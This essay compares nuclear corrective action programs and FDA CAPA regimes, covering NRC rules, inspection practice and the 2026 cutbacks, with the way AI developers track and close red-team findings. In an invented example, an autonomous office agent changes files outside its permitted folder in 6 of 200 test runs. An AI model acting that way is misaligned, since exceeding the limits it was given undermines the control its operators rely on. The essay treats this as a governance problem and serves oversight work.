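# Nuclear corrective action programs and pharmaceutical CAPA as models for closing out AI test findings

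## What corrective action systems do, and what an AI test finding is

Organizations use a corrective action system to record the problems they find, decide how serious each one is, remove the cause, and check that the problem has not come back. In the United States, regulators expect nuclear power plants, drug makers and medical device makers to run such a system, and federal inspectors read its records. Nuclear plants call it a corrective action program (CAP), while drug and device makers call it corrective and preventive action (CAPA).

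Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they have people try to make it misbehave. The developer then acts on each result, decides not to, or forgets about it. The nuclear and pharmaceutical industries have had decades to work out rules for this stage, and have made some expensive mistakes.

### Who runs these systems and who checks them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects U.S. commercial reactors. The NRC's *Corrective Action Program* defines such a program as the system a utility uses to find and fix problems at a plant, including judging their safety significance, setting priorities, and tracking each problem until it is corrected. The binding rule behind these programs sets requirements for two classes of problem. A plant must promptly identify and correct any condition adverse to quality, meaning any failure, deficiency,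 deviation or nonconformance. For a significant condition adverse to quality, the plant must also find the cause and keep the problem from repeating.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the other two regimes. For drugs, its *Q10 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2009) describes a model CAPA system. An international harmonization body drafted Q10 for adoption in the European Union, Japan and the United States. Q10 is guidance, so a company may choose another approach, but the underlying manufacturing regulations are binding.

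For medical devices, the FDA relies on a binding regulation, which it changed this year. Since February 2, 2026, the *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has required device makers to follow ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for quality systems, and to use the vocabulary of a companion standard, ISO 9000:2015. FDA training material from before that date describes the earlier rule, but its explanation of the basic terms is still useful. In the nuclear industry, NRC inspectors have used a new version of their procedure since September 1, 2026.

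### One misspelled word

Tartal gave the training talk *Corrective and Preventive Actions* to device makers when he was an FDA branch chief. He explains the differences between the basic terms using a misspelled word on one of his own slides.

If a presenter fixes a misspelled word on a slide, he has made a correction, but nothing stops the same mistake from turning up on the next slide. If he asks how the word got through, he may find that he never reviews his slides, or that his subject is full of hard words. Adding a spell-check to the way he prepares every talk is then a corrective action, because it removes the cause. If his slides have no mistakes yet, but he has seen misspellings cause trouble for another group that gives presentations, adding the same spell-check is a preventive action, because he does it before the mistake appears in his own slides.

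The formal definitions closely match the example. Tartal's 2014 slides, *Corrective and Preventive Action Basics*, take them from the 2005 edition of ISO 9000. A correction eliminates a detected nonconformity (a failure to meet a specified requirement). A corrective action eliminates its cause, and a preventive action eliminates the cause of a nonconformity that could happen but has not. The 2015 edition, which the device rule now uses, is slightly stricter about corrective action. It requires the action to eliminate the cause "and prevent recurrence", which the 2005 edition mentioned only in a note. The American National Standards Institute reproduces the new wording in *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action*.

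Tartal also imagines finding out later that the spell-checker has been changing other words in his presentation. He therefore has to check both that the new step catches mistakes and that it leaves everything else alone. The device rule in force until February 2026 required manufacturers to verify or validate every corrective and preventive action on both counts.

### Seven steps

With the local vocabulary set aside, the nuclear, drug and device systems share roughly one sequence.

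1. Record. Someone writes the problem down. Inspectors who follow the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) check that plant staff do this at a low threshold, so that small problems get in. The FDA's drug guidance has companies draw on complaints, rejected product, recalls, audits, inspection findings and trends in their own monitoring data. Device makers filter earlier, since Tartal tells them to set a threshold for entry and says that not every nonconformity belongs in CAPA.

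2. Grade. Someone decides how much the problem matters, and the grade sets the effort. At a nuclear plant the test is the actual or potential consequence for safety, security or radiation protection. For drugs, the FDA recommends that the depth of an investigation and the amount of paperwork rise with the risk.

3. Find the cause. Investigators ask why the problem happened and also how far it reaches, which nuclear staff call the extent of condition. (For the misspelled word: which other slides have it?) Tartal distrusts one answer in particular. When a company names training as the remedy over and over and the problem stays, he doubts that anyone looked very hard for the cause.

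4. Correct. The organization repairs the instance in front of it and, where the grade calls for it, removes the cause. This sounds like the easy part. Tartal nevertheless describes companies, in several industries, that investigated a problem, identified the right action and then never carried it out.

5. Verify. Someone checks that the fix works and has broken nothing else. For significant conditions adverse to quality, the NRC also has its inspectors look for an effectiveness review, a later check on whether the corrective action prevented a recurrence. If it did not, the plant has to come up with new actions.

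6. Close. Someone records the decision that the problem needs no further action. Closure can follow a successful fix, or it can follow a judgment that no fix was necessary. Tartal lists "no further action necessary" as a possible response alongside correction, corrective action and preventive action.

7. Trend. Someone reads many records together and looks for problems that repeat or share a cause. The FDA's stock example, which Tartal quotes, is a molding process that normally rejects 5% of what it makes. If the rate climbs to 10%, the manufacturer must investigate, even though each rejected part may look perfectly ordinary.

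Real programs do not follow these steps in order. An FDA diagram of CAPA under the earlier device rule begins with data analysis, which includes trending, and ends with a submission to management. It has no box for closure, although companies routinely close records.

### What red teams do and what they bring back

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. AI developers adopted the practice from cybersecurity. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites the definition in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Red teamers usually work in a controlled setting with the developer's cooperation, and they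 act as an adversary would. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

Pre-deployment testing covers everything that a developer or its contractors try on a model before release. It includes benchmarks, which put a fixed set of questions to every model and return a score, and red-teaming, which is less structured. *Reality Check* (2025) says red-teaming has an advantage over static benchmarks because it can simulate real-world use and because members of the public who take part may run into failures, for instance across languages or cultures, that expert testers would not have anticipated. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and other emergent properties, meaning traits that nobody deliberately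 built in.

An AI test finding is a recorded instance, from red-teaming or other testing, of a model doing something its developer says it should not do. It might be a prompt and the harmful answer it produced, or the log of a session in which a model working on its own took a forbidden step. A finding depends on the developer's own rules, just as a nonconformity depends on a specified requirement, so the same output can be a finding at one company and acceptable behavior at another. A worrying capability is not a finding by itself. If a model turns out to know a great deal about poisons, that is important to learn, but the developer has a finding only when the model uses that knowledge in a way the developer has ruled out.

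### Four ways a finding can end

A developer can fix the behavior so that testers can no longer produce it, reduce it so that it happens less often or does less harm, or accept it as a known risk and release the model anyway. The developer can also lose track of the finding and never decide what to do about it.

An organization can accept a finding without being negligent. Majumdar and colleagues say that organizations need not address every risk that red teamers identify, and the FDA's trainers present taking no further action on a small nonconformity as a normal choice for a device maker. An accepted finding differs from a lost one in that a later reader can see from the record who made the decision and why.

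To keep findings from getting lost, Majumdar and colleagues want developers to track them, rank them by risk, put mitigations in place and verify that the fixes cause no new problems. They write that red-teaming without these steps becomes a "performative exercise". Their list is sensible and matches much of the older corrective action sequence, but it leaves out the search for a cause, the closure decision and trending. A developer could follow it faithfully and still repair the same kind of failure one instance at a time.

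It is hard to say how often findings get lost. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming for generative AI or work close to it, and concluded that organizational resistance and inertia weaken the work. They also cite earlier research showing that companies have reputational reasons to keep red-team results private and that reorganizations erase institutional memory. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate a rate, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Still, these pressures can leave a finding without an owner.

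*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) makes a related complaint in comparing AI red-teaming with the cybersecurity practice it grew out of. Cybersecurity testers have a strong reporting culture, while AI red teams often work without any explicit accountability mechanism. The paper says the organization under test should, among other duties, keep the red team informed about the status of what it disclosed. Without those updates, testers cannot tell whether the developer fixed their finding, accepted it or lost track of it.

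### An invented finding: 6 runs in 200

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model that does office tasks on a computer without step-by-step supervision. Its instructions forbid changing any file outside one working folder. Testers give it the same task 200 times, and in 6 runs (3%) it changes a file outside that folder. A tester writes a record containing the model version, the text of the instruction, the count, and logs of the six runs, and sends it to the team that trains the model.

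Tartal could correct his misspelled word and check the slide to see that it was right. The six runs are over and can't be repaired, so the developer has only a failure rate. The molding process with 5% rejects is a closer comparison, but its manufacturer knew what reject rate was normal, whereas the instruction about the folder allowed no exceptions. The training team will probably try a fix, and at some point someone will want to close the record so that the release can go ahead.

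Independent review and trending are the strongest candidates from the nuclear, drug and device systems for governing what happens to that record. Under independent review, someone other than the training team has to agree before the record closes. Trending would compare the six runs with similar findings from other tests and earlier models.

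## How a US nuclear plant takes a problem from report to closure

The federal rule on corrective action at nuclear plants does not mention trending or independent review before closure. Plants do both to some degree, because other parts of the same regulation provide for some independent checking and NRC inspectors look for trending. An AI developer who copied only the corrective action rule would miss the two features that look most useful for test findings.

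### What Criterion XVI requires

The rule is Criterion XVI of Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations. Appendix B contains 18 criteria for quality assurance, the planned work that gives people confidence that a plant's safety equipment will do its job. They cover design, purchasing, inspection, records and audits, among other things.

Criterion XVI requires a plant to promptly correct any condition adverse to quality. For significant conditions, the plant must also determine the cause and act to "preclude repetition". It must document the condition, its cause and the action taken, and report them to "appropriate levels of management".

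These sentences leave much to the plant's judgment. They don't define "promptly" in days or give a test for "significant". For an ordinary condition they require only a repair, so on the wording alone a plant could replace the same leaking seal every spring without ever finding out why it leaks. They also don't require the plant to determine how far a problem extends or to check later that the fix worked, and they don't specify who may close a record. The NRC's *Corrective action*, the equivalent rule for packages that carry radioactive material, has nearly the same three sentences and the same gaps.

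Criterion XVI also doesn't call for preventive action in the sense that drug and device makers use the term, because it covers problems that have already happened at the plant. The NRC deals with problems that haven't happened there through what it calls operating experience. It expects plants to collect information about failures elsewhere, from NRC notices, vendors' defect reports and industry event reports, and to act on whatever applies to them.

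### Where the independent checks and the trending come from

Most of the independence in a nuclear plant's system comes from other criteria in Appendix B. Criterion I requires that quality assurance staff have enough authority and organizational freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that the solutions were carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. At Fermi 3, a reactor proposed for Michigan, the quality assurance program gave these staff the authority and responsibility to stop work, including at suppliers' sites, that departed from approved procedures or might endanger safety.

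Other criteria require checks on particular kinds of work. Someone other than the original designer must check a design, though that person may belong to the same organization. Someone other than the worker who did a job must inspect it. When a plant changes a procedure, the organizations that approved the original must approve the change, unless the plant designates another. A fix that takes one of these forms is therefore checked even if no one thinks of it as corrective action. Retraining gets no such check, and it is the remedy Tartal singled out for suspicion when he taught device makers.

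Criterion XVIII also requires planned and periodic audits of the whole quality assurance program by trained people with no direct responsibility for the areas they audit. Auditors can find a pattern of bad closures afterwards, but they do not hold up any single one. Together, these criteria give quality assurance staff the authority to verify any fix, but do not require them to verify every fix before the plant closes the record.

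Trending has a weaker legal basis. Under the NRC's 2026 inspection procedure, inspectors check whether a plant periodically analyzes its corrective action records in the aggregate, identifies low-level trends in equipment and human performance, and addresses them before they grow. Because the procedure is written for inspectors, it binds a plant only as far as a regulation or the plant's own commitments support it. Those commitments can be extensive, and may include the plant's quality assurance manual and NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Industry guidance also covers trending. A draft by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2010), was for plants still under construction and had separate sections on closure and on analyzing for adverse trends.

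| Feature | Criterion XVI | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt identification and correction | All conditions adverse to quality | |
| Finding the cause and precluding repetition | Significant conditions only | |
| Report to management | Significant conditions only | |
| Low threshold for writing a record | Absent | NRC inspection criteria |
| Extent of condition | Absent | NRC inspection criteria |
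| Effectiveness review | Absent | NRC inspection criteria, for significant conditions |
| Trending | Absent | NRC inspection criteria; industry guidance |
| Independent check of the fix | Absent | Criteria I, III, VI, X and XVIII of Appendix B, depending on the kind of fix |

In July 2026 the NRC proposed an Appendix T that builders of some new plants could choose to use in place of Appendix B. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), it would adopt quality terms from other industries and end NRC oversight of suppliers where appropriate. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the draft in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The committee wrote that Appendix B dates from 1970 and that a modern framework is needed, and it judged Appendix T an adequate substitute.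 Only a repeat build with the same safety equipment as the first plant of its design would qualify.

The proposal was probably still pending in October. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the NRC that month called a different rule, on reusing government test data, its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's 2025 executive order. Plants already running would presumably stay with Appendix B even if the proposal is adopted.

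### Two records about a diesel generator

Two invented records show how much the work can differ between problems. Both concern an emergency diesel generator, which powers a plant's safety equipment if the outside grid fails. In the first, a worker walking past sees oil seeping from a fitting. In the second, the generator loses power during a routine test, and mechanics find its fuel filter clogged.

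Staff write up each problem, usually in a condition report. The threshold for reporting is low, and plants also take in problems from audits, NRC inspectors and failures at other plants. A department that reports nothing may worry an inspector, because it can mean that staff have set the threshold too high. Workers who fear retaliation also keep quiet, so the NRC checks whether they feel free to raise concerns. Some plants have a separate employee concerns program, whose records only authorized people can read.

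Control room operators need the condition report almost at once, and it has to contain enough detail for them to make a cautious decision. Before anyone looks for a cause, the operators have to determine whether the generator can still do its job, which plant staff call operability. If it cannot, the plant's technical specifications (license conditions that state which equipment must work) may require action. Operators may also use a compensatory measure until the repair. In the invented case, they judge that the oil leak is too slow to stop the generator from running as long as it would have to in an emergency. They declare the generator with the clogged filter inoperable. They also ask about the plant's second generator, since both burn fuel from the same deliveries.

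The office agent failed in 6 of 200 runs, but no similar process requires anyone to decide whether people may keep using the model in the meantime.

Plant staff then screen the report and grade it. They may decide that the problem is not a condition adverse to quality, such as a broken chair in the canteen. Or they may class it as a condition adverse to quality, a significant condition adverse to quality, or a condition adverse to regulatory compliance. The last category covers breaches of requirements, including the many a plant may have outside Appendix B, such as those on security and workers' fitness for duty.

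The oil leak is a condition adverse to quality because it is a deficiency in safety equipment, even though the generator works. The screeners grade the fuel problem as significant because it could have disabled both generators at once. If the second generator's tank had been clean, they might reasonably have chosen a lower grade. Plants define the line between the two grades in their own procedures, and reasonable people will disagree about cases near it.

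The grade also affects how much error the NRC tolerates. An inspector can note a single failure to record a significant condition or evaluate its root cause, but for ordinary conditions looks for repeated failures.

For the oil leak, a mechanic opens the fitting and finds a worn gasket, and the investigation ends there. The fuel problem gets a root cause evaluation, the most thorough kind. Plants also use a lighter version, the apparent cause evaluation. The investigators find that the supplier had begun blending biodiesel into its fuel and that the plant's purchase specification did not forbid it. Biodiesel has been a concern at more than one real plant, and the NRC issued a notice about it in 2009.

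The investigators now have to ask how far the problem reaches, which the NRC's procedure splits into two questions. Extent of condition is whether the same problem exists elsewhere, so someone samples the second tank, the fuel for any other diesel engines on site, and the tanks at the company's other plants. Extent of cause is whether the same cause could produce other problems. Here the cause is a specification that let a supplier change its product without telling anyone, so the investigators also look at the specifications for lubricating oil and water treatment chemicals. The second search usually takes longer because it covers things that have not gone wrong.

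Sometimes plant staff evaluate a problem and cannot find its cause. Plants have rules for these cases when the event was more serious, and the NRC counts repeated failures to follow them against the plant. AI developers will need similar rules, since they often cannot say why a model did what it did.

The plant schedules the gasket job in its work control system for the next convenient date. Draining the fuel tank and replacing the filter is a correction. Rewriting the fuel purchase specification and testing each delivery before it goes into the tank are corrective actions to preclude repetition. The NRC expects the plant to track such actions to completion inside the CAP.

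A planner may have a good reason to postpone a job, such as an out-of-stock gasket, but the NRC still expects an evaluation of the delay, including what the plant will do in the interim or instead. For a slow leak, that might mean checking it weekly and limiting how fast it may drip. Canceling the job calls for the same evaluation. This requirement is useful because it makes a delay a decision that someone has to justify.

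The plant closes the leak record after a mechanic fits the new gasket, operators run the generator, and an inspector who did not do the work finds no oil. The NRC expects the plant to make sure that the completed work addresses the original condition, but does not expect an effectiveness review at this grade.

The fuel problem needs an effectiveness review, but the NRC's criterion doesn't specify when or how to do it. The review should establish whether bad fuel has reached the tank again, but a lazy reviewer could confirm only that the new specification exists. Even an honest review may be weak if it covers few deliveries. Suppose the supplier sends blended fuel in one delivery out of ten and the plant takes four deliveries before the review. All four would be clean about two times in three even if the plant had changed nothing. Waiting longer helps, and so does testing the new check directly,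 for example by sending it a sample that contains biodiesel. AI testers have an advantage here because they can rerun a model hundreds of times in an afternoon.

Managers and committees also read some of these records. Inspectors can attend a plant's corrective action meetings and draw on problems that its safety review committees have raised. But neither Criterion XVI nor the NRC's inspection criteria require a committee to approve a closure, so the strength of that review depends on the plant's procedures.

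### The dispute over volume and paperwork

A low threshold brings in many small problems, and someone has to read, grade, assign and close each one. By the mid-2010s, many in the industry thought this burden had itself become a problem. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that evaluates plants, published guidance on what it called cumulative impact, the combined burden of the procedures, processes and meetings that plants had added after performance shortfalls.

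The Utilities Service Alliance (USA), a group of plant operators, took up the guidance for its members. It argued that the extra layers made supervisors less effective and took resources away from running and maintaining the plant. This argument is partly about cost, but it is also about safety, because a manager who spends the morning approving actions on trivial reports has less time for problems like the clogged fuel filter.

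The alliance planned to assign fewer low-value corrective actions, send matters that were not adverse to quality to other systems, and study fewer problems individually and more in aggregate. NEI sent its members bulletins with similar goals. *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program* aimed to cut administrative requirements, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Issue Resolution to Enhance Safety and Reliability* called on station leaders to adopt common practices and tools.

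The alliance later reported that Prairie Island, a plant in Minnesota, had cut its CAP backlog by 90 percent, and that Hope Creek in New Jersey had halved its root cause evaluations and reduced its apparent cause evaluations by 20 percent. Prairie Island's business planning manager said the changes let staff concentrate on significant issues and resolve them promptly.

These figures come from the plants' own alliance, which had also limited the program to conditions adverse to quality and moved some of the other work to work management. The figures do not show how much of the drop in the backlog came from finishing work and how much came from moving it to another list. Fewer root cause evaluations may mean less waste, or that some significant problems got a less thorough evaluation. To tell which, one would need to know how often problems came back before and after the change, and the alliance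 did not report this.

### What NEI 16-07 proposed and what the NRC objected to

NEI put the wider version of this reform into a technical report, NEI 16-07, and sent the NRC a draft in May 2017 without requesting endorsement. The NRC replied in December with *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Observations on the Nuclear Energy Institute's Draft* (2017), in which it declined to endorse, accept or reject the draft but raised several concerns about it.

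Under the draft, a plant could handle conditions adverse to quality through approved processes outside the formal CAP, in some cases without a CAP entry. This went further than removing items like broken chairs from the CAP, because Criterion XVI covers conditions adverse to quality. The NRC pointed out that the same law would apply to a condition after it was moved, so the receiving system would have to meet every relevant requirement of Appendix B. It also warned that scattering the records could make adverse trends and growing backlogs harder for both the plant and the agency to see.

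The draft also narrowed the use of root cause analysis. A plant would do one only if a significant condition was high risk and its cause was ambiguous or complex. Otherwise, a lesser investigation would do. This avoids wasting skilled people's time on a formal inquiry into an obvious mistake, but a cause can look clear too early. In the diesel case, a lab report showing biodiesel would seem to settle the matter on the first day, and a plant that stopped there would blame the supplier and leave its own purchase specification unchanged. The NRC pointed out more generally that an inadequate analysis could leave the cause uncorrected. Criterion XVI requires plants to correct the cause of every significant condition, whatever its risk rating.

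The sharpest disagreement was over conditions that a plant cannot eliminate, or cannot practically eliminate. For these, the draft allowed an action that would "mitigate the consequences of the condition to an acceptable level" if the condition happened again. The NRC answered by quoting Criterion XVI, which requires action to preclude repetition. The NRC is clearly right about the text, because limiting the damage from a second failure does not prevent that failure. But NEI was describing a real difficulty, and it is worse for AI developers. They can often make a behavior rarer, but they can seldom show that a model will never do it again. If they adopted the nuclear wording for serious findings, they would have to leave all of them open or close many dishonestly.

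The NRC also thought the draft relied too heavily on Criterion XVI. Rules on fitness for duty and physical security refer to the CAP as well, so a plant that cut its program back to what Criterion XVI requires could violate them.

By 2026 the NRC and the industry had reached a working arrangement, at least on paper, that gave the industry much of the flexibility it wanted for lesser problems. The NRC now lists NEI 16-07 among the industry documents that a plant may commit to, though it notes that it has not endorsed them. In its inspection criteria, the NRC assumes that the work control system will handle many corrective actions. Inspectors look at everything a plant uses to find and fix deficiencies, whatever the plant calls it. But the NRC still expects plants to use the CAP itself to track corrective actions to preclude repetition of significant conditions.

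### When staff close a record to another system

The arrangement's weak point is the handover. Suppose the plant closes the oil leak record on the day someone creates the work order for a new gasket. The CAP database now lists the problem as finished, but the fitting is still dripping. Six months later, a planner who needs to shorten a maintenance outage sees a small job on a generator that has passed all its tests, and cancels it. His decision is reasonable given what he can see, because the work order may not show that it is the only open item left for a condition adverse to quality.

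The NRC's criteria for this failure include the evaluation of deferred and cancelled jobs. Inspectors also look for repeated cases in which plant staff put off work orders without weighing the risk, or did not notice that a completed job had failed to correct the condition. Inspectors can check only a sample, though, so the plant has to provide most of the protection. It could keep the original record open until the mechanic has finished, or mark the work order so that nobody can cancel it without sending it back to the CAP. An open record adds to the backlog, which Prairie Island's managers were proud of reducing. A mark on the work order is less of a burden, but it works only if planners respect it.

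AI developers are likely to face a similar problem. A training team can close a finding with a note that the next model will fix it. That model will have its own schedule and priorities, and unless someone carries the finding over, the people developing the model may not know they are expected to fix the problem.

Moving records out of the CAP also makes trending harder, even when every job gets done. For example, the gasket might fail three times in three years, and a mechanic might replace it each time under a separate work order. If none of those orders has a CAP record, an analyst who reads only the CAP won't see the pattern, and the probable cause, perhaps the wrong material or too much vibration, goes uncorrected. The alliance's plan to study more problems in aggregate depends on finding these small records, but the same plan moves many of them out of the CAP.

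The NRC looks for trends beyond the corrective action program, in sources such as rework lists, departments' own problem lists, and the workarounds operators use when equipment does not work properly. Inspectors may also look for signs that a plant has quietly accepted a long-standing defect. For example, engineers may have approved a part for use as it is, loosened the acceptance limit until the part passed, or allowed a safety margin to shrink. Each decision can be sound and properly signed, so someone who reads them one at a time has little reason to object. Staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had years of such small signs before they found, in 2002, that boric acid had eaten into the steel head of the reactor vessel.

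## How the NRC inspects corrective action programs, and the 2026 reduction

NRC inspectors cannot read every condition report, so they sample them in four overlapping ways. In 2026 the agency cut the time for one of these, visits by a team from outside the plant, by about 80 percent. NRC staff had proposed ending the routine visits, partly because the staff had counted a dozen more-serious problems over ten years and the teams had found none of them. An AI developer that pays outsiders to review its closed findings may face the same argument for ending those reviews.

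### Four layers of inspection

Most of the NRC's contact with a plant's corrective action program comes through resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at the plant full time. While they inspect something else, such as fire protection or a pump test, they check whether plant staff have recorded problems and graded them properly. The NRC sets aside 10 to 15 percent of the time on those inspections for these checks.

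Twice a year, inspectors review many records for trends. If a plant has made a string of small errors, they look for a shared cause that would be a concern in its own right. They are not supposed to count the small errors together as one large error.

An inspector studies a single issue in depth seven to nine times a year, spending roughly 12 hours each time. This can be a resident inspector, an inspector from another site, or a specialist from a regional office.

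Every three years, a two-person NRC team spends about a week inspecting the corrective action program. The team chooses records from the whole period since the last visit and traces some issues back at least five years, because an eroding pipe or a slow buildup of boric acid can look harmless in any single year. It then writes a judgment of whether the program works, based on its own results and those of other inspections.

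The version that the NRC issued in October 2023 had the same four layers, with different hours.

| Layer | In force from January 2024 | Issued September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews within other inspections | 10–15% of the time on those inspections | 10–15% of the time on those inspections |
| Trend reviews | 2 a year, about 20 hours in all | 2 a year, 20–24 hours in all |
| In-depth follow-ups | 4–8 a year, about 74 hours in all at a two-reactor site | 7–9 a year, 90–110 hours in all |
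| Team inspection | About 250 hours every 2 years | 64–81 hours every 3 years |
| Team inspection, hours per year | About 125 | 21–27 |

The extra follow-ups replace about a quarter of the lost team hours. At a two-reactor site, the three inspection layers that have their own budgets fell by a third, from about 219 hours a year to about 146.

### Good and bad performance

NRC inspectors can test how well a plant records its problems by looking for problems themselves. If they find oil under a diesel generator, they search the plant's records for the leak. The plant does well if someone wrote it up before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors count it against the plant if workers repeatedly failed to report leaks they knew about, or if the NRC keeps noticing trends that the plant's own analysts missed.

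Evaluation is harder for outsiders to check. Inspectors read the plant's reasoning and decide whether it supports the grade, the cause and the extent of condition. One wrong grade on a significant condition is enough to count against the plant.

The clearest evidence of a poor correction is a repeat of the same failure. If the hypothetical generator's fuel filter clogs again, inspectors ask what the plant did after the first clog and why that wasn't enough. They also look for effectiveness reviews that found a problem the plant then didn't act on.

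Inspectors do not have to apply every criterion to every record. The team writes its assessment in prose and does not give a score. It must support a negative conclusion with examples of deficient performance, but these can be minor.

### Why inspectors ask about retaliation

None of these checks works well if workers are afraid to record problems, and the database alone cannot show whether they are. Inspectors therefore ask workers whether they would raise a safety concern with a supervisor or the NRC, and whether they know of anyone who faced retaliation for doing so.

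The NRC wants most of these workers to be non-supervisors, from different departments and with different lengths of service, including contractors who have been on site for at least six months. If inspectors use a focus group, everyone in it must be at the same supervisory level, and the inspector who runs it must have had training. Suggested questions include whether a supervisor has to approve an entry before it goes into the system, whether the person who reported a problem hears what became of it, and how managers react when a safety concern threatens the schedule.

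The NRC lists reasons besides retaliation that workers may not report problems. Those who already work too much overtime may not want to create more work, and others may have given up after seeing earlier problems go uncorrected. Closing an issue carelessly can therefore discourage future reports as well as leave that problem unsolved. An AI red team could likewise report less if it never hears what the developer did with its findings.

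Inspectors can also look at how many allegations workers take to the NRC. One warning sign is a jump to at least double the industry average in a year.

The 2026 revision made this work optional. It cut the team's scope from four areas to one, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a slide presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy. The team still reviews the corrective action program, but no longer reviews the plant's use of operating experience, its self-audits, or its climate for raising concerns. Inspectors may use one of their yearly follow-ups for any of these, and resident inspectors can still notice signs of trouble day to day. But a plant could now go years without a round of interviews, even though the NRC still lists a climate free of fear among the things its inspectors are meant to confirm.

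### Two years or three

The NRC had argued about how often to conduct the team inspection almost since it began. The inspection was annual in a 1999 pilot. Several senior inspectors filed formal objections, saying that it took two or three years to learn whether a plant's corrective actions had worked, and the agency switched to inspecting every two years. In 2019 staff proposed a three-year interval, then withdrew the proposal, and in 2022 they recommended keeping the two-year interval. The five commissioners who head the agency voted on that recommendation between December 2022 and February 2023.

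Three commissioners voted to keep the team inspection every two years. Chair Hanson saw no compelling reason to change an inspection that produced more findings than any other baseline inspection, the kind every plant gets (*Chair Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, 2022). Baran added that it was the only baseline inspection that examined safety culture, and that weak corrective action gives early warning of decline elsewhere at a plant (*Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, 2023). He also objected to a plan to cut the visit from 250 hours to 180, saying the staff had made no safety case for it. Crowell thought it was a bad time to inspect less, because companies hoping to build new reactors would need the public to trust the existing ones (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, 2023).

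The strongest argument on the other side came from *Commissioner Caputo's comments on SECY-22-0087*. She wrote that other inspectors have already reviewed the plant's handling of its problems several times by the time a team arrives, so the team is reviewing those earlier reviews. She thought the team's distinctive contribution was its five-year view, and that a visit every three years would suit this better because successive reviews would overlap less. Wright wanted to give plants more time for their corrections to take effect, and cited a staff estimate that the change would save the work of 2.5 full-time employees a year (*Commissioner David A. Wright's Comments on SECY-22-0087*).

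Both sides relied on a 2020 staff review that had not settled the question. Caputo quoted its statement that less frequent visits would increase the risk of missing a significant issue between inspections, while Wright, who was on the same side, summarized it as finding no such increase. The dispute was over which side had to prove its case. Hanson and his allies wanted evidence before changing something important. Caputo and Wright cited the NRC's efficiency principle, under which the agency should choose whichever effective option uses the fewest resources. The NRC issued the Commission's direction in March 2023, and the revised procedure kept both the two-year interval and the 250 hours.

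### The staff's proposal and the Commission's decision

Three years later the staff wanted to go much further. In 2024 Congress had told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and a 2025 executive order told it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. In response, King (2026), the NRC's top staff official, proposed a 38 percent cut in baseline inspection hours in SECY-26-0014, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. He pointed out that plants perform better than they did when the current system began in 2000. For example, the number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent.

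The NRC grades its findings by color: Green for very low safety significance, White for low, then Yellow and Red. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the problem identification and resolution procedure, more than under any other. Twelve were White, and the case against the team inspection depended on the fact that the teams had found none of the twelve. King proposed to move the team's work into the yearly follow-ups and to send a team only when a region had reason to worry about a plant.

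The commissioners accepted most of the package but not this part. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* agrees that better performance justifies less oversight but supports keeping a team in the baseline program, because all the other areas depend on a plant's ability to correct its problems. Wright had argued in 2023 that the other inspections left room for fewer team visits, but *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* says that leaving the work to resident inspectors would lose "a fresh perspective".

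*Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) recorded the Commission's decision on March 25. The staff had to keep the team inspection, hold it every three years, remove two people from the team and limit the inspection to corrective action programs. The memorandum did not specify the number of hours. In May the NRC budgeted 105 to 121 hours, and on September 1 it reduced this to 64 to 81 to fit a one-week visit. Most of the cut in hours per year therefore came from the Commission's decision, but the staff's later change cut the remaining hours by roughly a third.

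### Does a lack of White findings mean a lack of value?

There were only twelve White findings, which partly explains why none came from the teams. King did not report how many of the 972 findings came from teams, though Caputo had written in 2023 that most came from the other inspections. If the teams made one finding in ten, and theirs were as likely to be White as anyone else's, all twelve White findings would come from other inspectors by chance about 28 percent of the time. If the teams made one finding in four, that would happen about 3 percent of the time.

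But the teams also used more than half of the separately budgeted hours at a typical two-reactor site, so it is hard to attribute their finding no White problems to luck. The staff were probably right that a team is a poor way to find such problems, because resident inspectors are on site when a pump fails, while a team mostly reads records of past events.

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell objected that the staff's argument "misrepresents the purpose of this team inspection", which is mainly to judge whether a plant's own system is healthy enough to catch problems early, not to find White problems. NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026) supports him, because it treats the team inspection as an exception among baseline inspections on the grounds that the team assesses matters that may not amount to findings. For example,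 a team might notice that a plant's effectiveness reviews have become perfunctory before anything breaks. That would probably be a Green finding or a minor remark, and if the plant acted on it, the White finding that might have followed would never be counted.

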